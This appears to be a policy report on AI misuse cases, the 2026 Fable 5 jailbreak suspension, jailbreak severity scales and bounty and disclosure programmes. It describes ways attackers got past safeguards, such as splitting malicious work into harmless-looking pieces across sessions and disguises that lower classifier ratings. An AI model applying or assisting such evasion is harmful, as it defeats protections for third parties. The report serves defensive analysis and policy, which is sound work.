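Developers have far more data than outside researchers, because they can examine whole accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One investigation began when a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Staff followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of biologists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. An inquiry into a Russian influence operation began with a tip from an outside investigative project, and another began with a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service.

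Several of the cases show the same weakness as the espionage campaign. Claude refused nine of the ten openly malicious requests made by an Iranian user developing malware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons also divided its work and hid its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group went as far as test-firing a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and the group returned to Claude to find out why.

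Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time miss connections between requests. In biology, the same question can serve medicine or weapons research. Anthropic holds that a classifier alone cannot allow the benefits and prevent the harm in this field, and that developers also need to retain data and verify who their users are.

After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect automated attacks earlier. In 2026 it added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and built detectors based on the behaviour of groups it had banned. Google reports that it disabled accounts and other assets and used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and model. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that were developing malware and linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups. Evidence of the work appeared on the groups'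 Telegram channel.

Real cases can give developers better training examples than invented ones, because real cases show how attackers combine jailbreaks with false identities, several accounts and stolen access keys. But listing the changes a developer made after an attack doesn't show how well they worked. The report on the espionage campaign, for example, gives no figures for how much earlier Anthropic would now detect a similar campaign.

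### What the records leave out

The number of recorded cases depends on how much misuse there is and on how much of it developers detect and publish. Suppose a company's users carry out 1,000 harmful operations in one year and it detects 10 per cent of them, or 100. The next year, better safeguards reduce the number to 600, but better monitoring raises the detection rate to 25 per cent, so the company finds 150. Its records show a 50 per cent increase although misuse fell by 40 per cent. Recorded cases can also fall while misuse rises, if attackers learn to hide or move to systems that nobody monitors. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the cyber abilities of the leading commercial ones, and that criminals can buy jailbroken models on underground markets.

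Companies also choose which cases to publish, and one that publishes nothing may look safer than one that reports its failures. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they can't show how common each kind of misuse is. The report also devotes much space to Chinese laboratories that used Claude's answers to train their own models, a problem in which Anthropic has a commercial stake.

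A ban does not show that a developer prevented any harm. The operator of the platform for biologists regained access within days, and also changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. The group in Yemen had already built simulation software that worked without Claude. Bans can still delay attackers and cost them money, especially if companies share what they know, as Anthropic did with other laboratories in the biology case. Measuring the effect would require following the attackers after the ban, but a developer usually loses sight of them when they leave its service.

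The absence of a recorded AI-assisted biological attack is also only weak evidence that safeguards work. Anthropic says its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well short of being able to meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research. Even if their safeguards had failed completely, there might have been no disaster. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

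One of its cases shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Anthropic says its classifiers kept this work off the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave mainly clerical help. If that is right, the safeguards limited the harm, but only because the models still available to the researcher were weak. Apart from one case of copying, the company found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since Fable 5 was publicly available for less than three of the nine months and only vetted users had access to Mythos.

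The record is more informative about hacking because the models were already good enough to be useful to attackers. In both the espionage campaign and the Gemini case, attackers got past the safeguards and third parties suffered losses.

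## The Fable 5 suspension and the scales for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after learning of one reported jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for nearly three weeks. Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and people had no agreed standard for judging that. Anthropic proposed a rating scale within days of the model's return, and the Frontier Model Forum published another in November.

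### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. An AI hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

The government acted on a different report, from researchers at Amazon. By Anthropic's account, they had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

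On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access for 19 days.

Nobody seems to dispute these dates, but the description of what Amazon's researchers did comes from Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* follows Anthropic's account closely but says only that the researchers "allegedly" found a bypass.

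### Whether the bypass helped attackers

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers no new capabilities. In its own tests, many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, an attacker blocked from Fable 5 could have used another model.

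The claim rests on Anthropic's word, and the company wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, but it did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance each was given. Guidance matters because a flaw is much easier to find once someone has pointed to the right part of the program.

The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. The technique might have unlocked more on a harder task. To rule that out, testers would have to try it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos 5, but does not describe such a test.

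The newsletter Resilient Cyber explains the government's concern as one of national security, since a leading model that someone can jailbreak into producing cyberattacks would be dangerous in the wrong hands. This is the newsletter's own explanation, and neither it nor Anthropic quotes an official replying to the claim about weaker models. Anthropic's evidence covers what Fable 5 did in one report, so it doesn't fully address the concern about what a jailbroken Fable 5 could do.

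Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested its safeguards before and after the patch and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to an official verdict, but only Anthropic reports it, and it concerns the safeguards in general rather than Amazon's technique.

There is little independent evidence. Resilient Cyber mentions that the security specialist Katie Moussouris discussed on a podcast her review of parts of Amazon's report. It seems to count her on Anthropic's side but does not quote her. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but that doesn't rule out a narrow one like Amazon's, or even a universal one. FAR.AI also found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak has gotten that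 model to help with cyberattacks.

### The safety margin

Anthropic calls the bypass minor because of the way it sets its classifiers. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- *Prohibited use*, such as ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and theft of data. The classifiers should block all of it.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits. Anthropic intends to block it until it can better identify who is asking.
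- *Low-risk dual use*, such as scanning public systems or finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- *Benign use*, such as fixing known flaws, debugging and analysing logs. Any blocks here are probably false positives.

A classifier that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would miss some dangerous ones that looked a little safer than they were. Anthropic therefore also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

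A simplified example shows how the margin limits a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier rates every request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything rated 50 or higher, while harmful requests normally rate at least 70. A disguise that lowers a request's rating by 15 points gets a 60-point request through at 45, but the user obtains only something from the margin. The same disguise fails for a ransomware request rated 90, which still rates 75. If the developer widens the margin by blocking everything rated 30 or higher, the disguised 60-point request is blocked too. Even the mildest harmful request then needs a disguise that lowers its rating by more than 40 points, instead of more than 20.

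A real disguise may lower some ratings more than others. It might hide a particular kind of malware very well but do little for other requests. The margin therefore protects best against weak, general disguises, and it burdens people whose harmless requests look slightly suspicious.

Anthropic places Amazon's technique among the minor jailbreaks and says it involved only routine defensive work. That description fits finding the vulnerabilities better than demonstrating an exploit. In a list published days later, Anthropic classifies writing exploits as high-risk dual use and says it blocks models from generating them automatically. Its argument that the exploit demonstration was minor depends mostly on the claim that every other model could write the same code.

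### The patch and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier. The company says that in the few cases where the classifier does not block Amazon's technique, the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the block rate of over 99 per cent, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general praise to CAISI. The post also gives no block rate for altered versions of the technique, which Peng and colleagues found harder to block in their experiments.

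When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse, but if Anthropic is right about its abilities, the patch took very little away from attackers. If the patch did take away something important, the original bypass was more serious than Anthropic claims.

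The patch may have mattered more for restoring access to the model. Anthropic does not say that the government required the patch, but it built the classifier with officials and announced it on the day they lifted the controls.

Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags. Classifiers could also interfere with harmless reading about security. While preparing his article, Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, and it switched him to Opus 4.8.

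### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A developer that receives many jailbreak reports has to triage them, or decide which to handle first. Resilient Cyber argues that developers will always need to do this, citing a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Software companies have long ranked flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each from 0 to 10. Anthropic wanted an equivalent for jailbreaks that governments could also use, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

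Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores:

1. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for work at expert level, or for a large speed-up of experts' own work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that an expert must sift for the few correct answers scores lower.
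2. *Breadth* is the number of targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on. It scores zero if it works on only one vulnerability.
3. *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. The skill that counts here is skill with language models, not with hacking.
4. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero.

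If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy and public it is.

The scale needs the stopping rule because it adds scores from different axes. Adding scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger. For example, if one point on any axis tripled the danger, two points would multiply it by nine. But a score of zero would then leave the danger unchanged instead of reducing it to nothing. A useless jailbreak that was easy and widely known could still get a high total, so Anthropic has to exclude it separately.

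Adding the scores also lets very different jailbreaks tie. One that scores 4 for capability gain and zero on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, though the first might give a skilled group a very dangerous weapon. Partly to handle such cases, Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum. A scorer can raise it if, for example, the technique exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak.

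Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in log4j, a program component that records events. The conference paper *Log4shell* explains that specially crafted text could make log4j contact an outside server and run code from it. The flaw came to light in December 2021.

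If a jailbroken model had found the log4j flaw that month, before anyone else knew of it, the capability gain would have been large because no other tool could have found it. The jailbreak might have scored zero for breadth if it worked on nothing else, but a scorer could still have raised the final level because so much software used log4j.

Now suppose someone uses the same kind of jailbreak today and the model finds the same flaw. The model has done the same thing as before, but every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

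By contrast, Log4Shell has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, as anpa1200 notes in *Worked Examples*. CVSS rates the flaw, which is still dangerous on any unpatched server, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's options. A CJS-0 jailbreak can therefore help someone exploit a CVSS 10 flaw.

If Anthropic's claim about weaker models is right, Amazon's bypass would also be CJS-0, and the order that took Fable 5 offline would have been a response to a jailbreak at the bottom of the scale. But an official who believed the technique could reach harder targets would rate its capability gain higher and might assign it a quite different level. The scale makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree, but testing would have to settle the question. Anthropic also wrote the zero-gain rule after the dispute, and the rule gives decisive weight to the argument Anthropic had just made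 in its own defence.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework closely resembles Anthropic's proposal. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* notes the likeness and says that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, may have contributed to the framework, but it found no confirmation. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

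The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Together, the scores produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating.

| | Anthropic's draft scale | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
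| Zero capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools; scoring stops | Nothing beyond existing models or tools; normal policies apply |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | Zero for a single vulnerability; higher for more targets and tasks | Zero for a single action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
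| Ease of use | Higher when the model does more and the user needs less skill with AI | Zero if experts must steer it; 3 if a novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Zero for a technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential; full score if public | Zero if finding it takes great expense, special access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |

The Forum's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain unless it produces a better attack than those for sale. Tom's Hardware adds that a zero does not mean the jailbreak is harmless or that a developer can ignore it.

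The same jailbreak could fit both ends of the Forum's capability scale. Suppose it removes every safeguard from a weak model. The model then does everything it could do without safeguards, which suggests a 3. But if attackers can already get better help elsewhere, the jailbreak adds nothing, which suggests a 0. A 0 fits the Forum's emphasis on gain, and the Forum should make this explicit in the final version.

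The top score for scope, a 3, is also easier to reach than the word "universal" might suggest. A technique qualifies if it helps with both finding vulnerabilities and writing malware, since these are unrelated kinds of work. It might still fail on most requests in the cyber domain and fall well short of FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters.

### A baseline that moves

Both scales compare a jailbreak with whatever else attackers can use, and this baseline changes over time. More than a year before the new framework, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question for the industry.

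Suppose a hacking job takes an expert 100 hours by hand and 60 with the best tool available. A jailbroken model cuts it to 10, so the jailbreak saves 50 hours compared with that tool. A rival company then releases a model with weak safeguards that does the job in 15 hours for anyone who asks. The jailbreak now saves only five hours, and its rating falls sharply, even though the jailbroken model's developer has improved nothing. Attackers are better off, because they can now save most of those 50 hours without a jailbreak.

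The lower rating is still useful to a developer deciding what to patch first, because blocking this jailbreak would now do little to hinder attackers. But it would be a misleading measure of danger to the public. A government that relied only on the ratings might see jailbreaks being rated less severe while cyberattacks became easier.

Companies can also underrate a jailbreak because it works on their rivals' models too. Suppose the same jailbreak works on the leading models of three companies and cuts the job from 60 hours to 10 on each. If each company treats the other two models as available alternatives, each finds no capability gain and rates its own case zero. A patch by one company would do almost nothing to protect the public, but if all three patched, the job would take attackers 60 hours again. Scorers can avoid this problem by leaving out of the baseline any model that needs the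 same jailbreak.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its score rises with the number of companies affected:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of companies whose models the technique works on, M the share of models, R the share of test subjects it can be adapted to, and F the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, the technique works on models from three of five companies and on seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80 per cent. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24), or 6.95. A jailbreak that works everywhere scores highest for reach, which would make the three companies' shared problem obvious. But the formula has no term for capability gain, so a technique that extracted freely available facts from every model could outscore one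 that extracted something dangerous from a single model.

Capability gain can also be ambiguous when a model saves labour without adding knowledge. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 relied mostly on free hacking tools, so a scorer who looked only at the tools might find little gain, even though Claude did most of the tactical work. According to Mitchell, Anthropic's scale counts a material reduction in the time, expertise or resources needed as a gain, but two scorers could still disagree about how many points the saved labour deserves.

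### Who assigns the score

The developer is often best placed to score a jailbreak of its own model because it can run the model without safeguards, read the records of real use and compare the results with its other models. But it also has reasons to score low, since a high rating could bring bad publicity, an expensive patch or a government order. Disagreement can arise even before scoring, as in SecurityWeek's story, where Anthropic and the hacker disputed whether there had been a jailbreak at all.

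The Forum can offer common rules, but it is not fully independent. Meserole (2026), its executive director, described it to Congress as an industry-supported non-profit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies compete, so each has some reason to question a rival's low score. But they share an interest in a scale under which any of them would rarely have to withdraw a product.

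Resilient Cyber compares a scale run by AI companies to one run by software vendors to rate flaws in their own products, and favours having a body such as the security organisation OWASP run it instead. OWASP is already developing a broader scale, AIVSS, which also covers dangers such as corrupted training data. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

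An outside scorer needs enough information to check the capability gain. In the Fable 5 case, the scorer would have had to see Amazon's technique, the tasks it worked on, and how many attempts and hints each weaker model needed. CAISI or another trusted tester could have repeated the comparison without making the technique public.

### Lessons from software severity scores

CVSS gave software companies a common way to describe how severe a flaw is, but many organisations also used it to decide which flaws to fix first. A severity score alone is a poor guide because it does not show whether criminals are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing flaws by CVSS severity was no better than choosing them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal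 agencies with a decision procedure called SSVC.

Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS can cover the same amount of risk as under a CVSS-based policy with an eighth of the repair work. But EPSS doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do to a particular organisation.

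The new jailbreak scales improve on CVSS severity scores by including ease of use and discovery. But these factors don't measure how many people are using a jailbreak. A jailbreak that three criminal groups are using today deserves attention before an equally public one that nobody has tried. Developers have some evidence of use in their account records, though they cannot see jailbreaks used on rivals' services or on downloaded models.

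The scales also rate a technique without regard to what the model can access. Kumari reports Microsoft's advice to judge incidents by their consequences, which would account for access, but only if deployers do the extra work. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

### Why biology needs its own scale

Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, and their scores would be misleading for biology, partly because capability gain is harder to measure there. Anthropic could check whether eight models wrote working exploit code by asking them for it and testing the results on a computer. Nobody can safely test whether a model's instructions would produce a dangerous pathogen, so a score for capability gain would depend far more on expert opinion. Because a zero ends the scoring, one mistaken opinion could end the assessment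 of a dangerous jailbreak.

An attacker also faces different obstacles after getting the answer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that cyber threats have become real faster than others partly because the work is already digital. It recommends that evaluators record the physical constraints that remain. In biology, these include obtaining materials and doing difficult laboratory work, which may take months after the last prompt. Anthropic's weaponisation axis measures skill with language models, so a prompt that any beginner could use would get a high score even if almost nobody could carry out the instructions.

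Scoring breadth could produce the opposite error, underrating a dangerous jailbreak. In cybersecurity, a technique that works on only one vulnerability gets a zero for breadth because the attacker needs other techniques for other targets. But in biology, a capable group that lacked only one step would need a technique for that step alone.

The Log4Shell example also doesn't carry over to biology because there is no comparable fix for a published method of making a pathogen more dangerous. Once a software flaw is public, attackers can find it easily, but defenders can scan for it and install a patch. Vaccines or treatments may take much longer to develop. A jailbreak that repeats published biological information may add little for an expert, but it could help a less skilled person find the right method among many wrong ones. A biology scale would have to count that help even when every fact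 in the answer was already public.

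## How developers look for jailbreaks and take reports of them

A developer can rate or patch a jailbreak only after someone finds it and tells the right staff. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for some jailbreaks but require the finders to keep them confidential. Most other large developers exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes or have no programme.

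### Testing before and after release

Developers first search for jailbreaks with their own staff and with automated attackers, such as the one OpenAI built for its Atlas browser. Several also bring in outside testers before a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's comparison of nine developers, reports that OpenAI gave these testers at most two to three weeks of continuous access. The UK AI Security Institute also saw prototype safeguards for GPT-5.5 and unpublished details of how the monitoring system worked, which made the test demanding because the testers could design attacks around the defence.

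Google DeepMind gave outside testers Gemini 3.1 Pro with the relevant safety filters switched off. This helps the testers learn what the model could do for an attacker, but not whether the filters would stop the attack. Meta hired a company to test whether its Muse Spark model could resist jailbreaks. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

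A few teams working for a few weeks will miss jailbreaks that the public finds later, so some developers offer bounties after release. Outside businesses also collect jailbreaks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies. The bounty programme 0DIN claimed that, by its own count, it already had 11 jailbreaks when a single one led to Fable 5's withdrawal, but this claim also advertises its service.

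### What six companies offer

OpenAI (2026) pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards, twice what it offered in the spring. The programme began as a temporary contest on GPT-5.5 and became permanent in July. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). For the original contest, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to get answers to all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Someone who split a project into innocent-looking parts across several sessions would not have qualified.

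Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Accepted participants get a set of harmful questions to try and free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic sets the payment at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing an NDA. People who report a jailbreak can publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same technique to other companies.

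OpenAI's public programme covers prompt injection but not jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) accepts an injection only if it works at least half the time, which spares staff from investigating flukes. But an attack that works on one agent in ten would not qualify, even though it could still harm many people.

The table compares these programmes with those of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and DeepSeek. The entries for these four come mainly from the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence ends on 3 June 2026. The four developers' rules on confidentiality, grading and response times apply to ordinary flaws, since none of them runs a bounty for jailbreaks.

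| Company | What it pays for | Where anyone can report a jailbreak | Confidentiality | Published grading rules | Stated response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks in biology, $50,000; prompt injection | No open channel | NDA for jailbreaks | The challenge, but not how staff grade answers | None |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks in biology, up to $35,000 | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 only, unpaid | NDA for biology, even after a fix; agreed timing for cyber | Draft scale for cyber; none for biology | None for biology |
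| Google | AI security flaws, up to $20,000 | Feedback button and legal form | Finder decides when to publish, but should give notice | Rewards by product and type of flaw | "Promptly", with no deadline |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, $500 to $30,000 | No dedicated channel | Finder allows reasonable time to investigate | None given | None |
| SpaceXAI | Conventional security flaws, up to $20,000 | A safety email address | Secret until the company closes the report | Internal matrix of impact and likelihood | Usually a day to assess, three weeks to resolve |
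| DeepSeek | No public programme found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The Institute contradicts itself about Meta. It praises the company in its summary for bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but its detailed evidence lists bounties only for privacy and security. The table follows the detailed evidence.

The bounties look less generous given the work involved. In Anthropic's public challenge of 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and found one universal jailbreak. At that rate, Anthropic's $35,000 bounty pays about $9.50 per hour of all participants' work, and OpenAI's $50,000 bounty about $13.50. A specialist who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere would have to expect success within 350 hours at Anthropic, or 500 at OpenAI, to earn as much. This may be one reason why experts outside Anthropic's programme found universal jailbreaks that its bounty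 hunters had missed.

OpenAI can pay more for a software flaw than for a universal jailbreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports base payments of up to $100,000 for exceptional findings. But the normal maximum for a critical flaw in ChatGPT is $30,000 before bonuses, so a universal jailbreak earns more than most critical software flaws.

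### What the safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute includes bug bounties among the six indicators in its risk assessment category. The others include tests of dangerous capabilities, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, and outside testing before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in this category, Meta a D+, SpaceXAI a D− and DeepSeek an F.

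The Institute's staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the evidence, although not every expert graded every category. They used written standards for each letter grade but chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades, so a B and two Cs, worth 3, 2 and 2 points, would average 2.33, or a C+.

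A company's grade is therefore a poor guide to how it handles jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind got the same C+ as the two companies that pay for jailbreaks. The panel also received its evidence before Anthropic opened its cyber channel and before OpenAI doubled its biology bounty. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report about themselves.

### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

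Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave reviewed the channels for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026 for AI Frontiers. They quote Google as saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes a vulnerability programme the wrong place to report them. Google relies instead on the reporting tools in its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments and Sangfor's experience largely support this claim. Google has a point about the underlying weakness, which no classifier removes. But a developer can block the reported technique now and work on the cause for years.

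Cost is a better argument for caution. If Google paid $35,000 for each of the 249 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would spend about $8.7 million. Google could avoid that expense by paying only once for each class of jailbreak, or by taking reports without paying for them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can press a thumbs-down button and label an answer unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. A separate form covers unlawful content, but Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee action. Neither tool has a place to describe the jailbreak technique, so a reviewer who sees only one bad answer may not learn that the same method works on hundreds of other requests.

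SpaceXAI tells people to email reports about its models' behaviour. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed it a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. Staff may have acted on the report without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing cannot know whether to wait, send more evidence or warn someone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability is one reason for such silence.

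Both authors have a stake in better channels for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety non-profit MATS, finds jailbreaks himself and could earn money and credit from wider bounty programmes. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and publishes the rankings in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI would probably get more work if the industry paid more attention to jailbreaks. Readers can easily check the two men's complaints about the programme terms, because the companies publish the main terms, but have only their word for how companies treated them.

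### Confidentiality and private grading

An NDA makes sense while a jailbreak still works, since criminals could use a published technique before the developer blocks it. But Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed and details of the classifiers, and it has no stated end date. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

If a researcher in Anthropic's programme finds a technique that also works on models from OpenAI and Google, the published terms require her to get Anthropic's permission before telling those companies. Anthropic keeps the right to share or publish whatever she submits, so it could warn them itself, but she cannot make it do so. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for ordinary software flaws, however, Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to every AI company affected.

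Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber channel to outside pressure. Anthropic set it up after the government had forced Fable 5 offline, when the company badly needed to show that it could handle reports. The timing fits, but Anthropic may have another reason for treating biology differently: publishing a software flaw lets defenders fix it, whereas publishing a way to get dangerous biological information gives them much less to act on. That would justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should need permission to warn another developer.

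The companies also grade the reports themselves, and they have one more reason to grade low because they pay the bounties. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of these companies, finds that they dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. A participant who thinks a company graded her jailbreak too low can't show it to anyone else.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. But a detailed rubric would help participants exploit weaknesses in the grading, as some did in Anthropic's first test, and attackers might learn from a biology rubric which details matter most. A developer could limit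 both problems by publishing the standard and keeping the test questions secret.

Some people avoid these terms by posting jailbreaks publicly. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* identifies the hacker who claimed to have broken Fable 5 in June as Pliny the Liberator. He also posted what he described as the model's internal instructions. Anthropic disputed the jailbreak and did not confirm that the instructions were genuine, so his claims remain unverified. Outsiders would have had even less evidence to assess if he had announced a jailbreak without publishing the technique.

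### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is a long-established compromise in software security between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it immediately. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, and the two agree on a delay, usually of up to a few months, during which the maker confirms the flaw and prepares a fix. The finder publishes when the fix is released or the delay ends. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and users learn from the publication why they should install the fix.

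Anthropic follows this practice when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch is released if that is sooner, though it allows exceptions. Its biology bounty sets no comparable date after which researchers may publish jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models.

The same deadlines would not work as well for jailbreaks, partly because one technique can work on many companies' models. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak to three developers and plans to publish after 30 days. Two block it before then, but the third never answers. If she publishes on day 30, criminals can use the technique on the third company's model. If she waits until all three have blocked it, the third company can delay publication indefinitely. And if the technique also works on an open-weight model, criminals could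 still use it on copies people have already downloaded, however long she waits.

Jailbreaks are also usually harder to fix completely than software flaws. A software maker can often correct the faulty code, after which publishing the flaw does little harm to anyone who has installed the fix. But a patch for a jailbreak usually leaves some variations of it working, so a detailed description of the old technique gives attackers a starting point for a new one.

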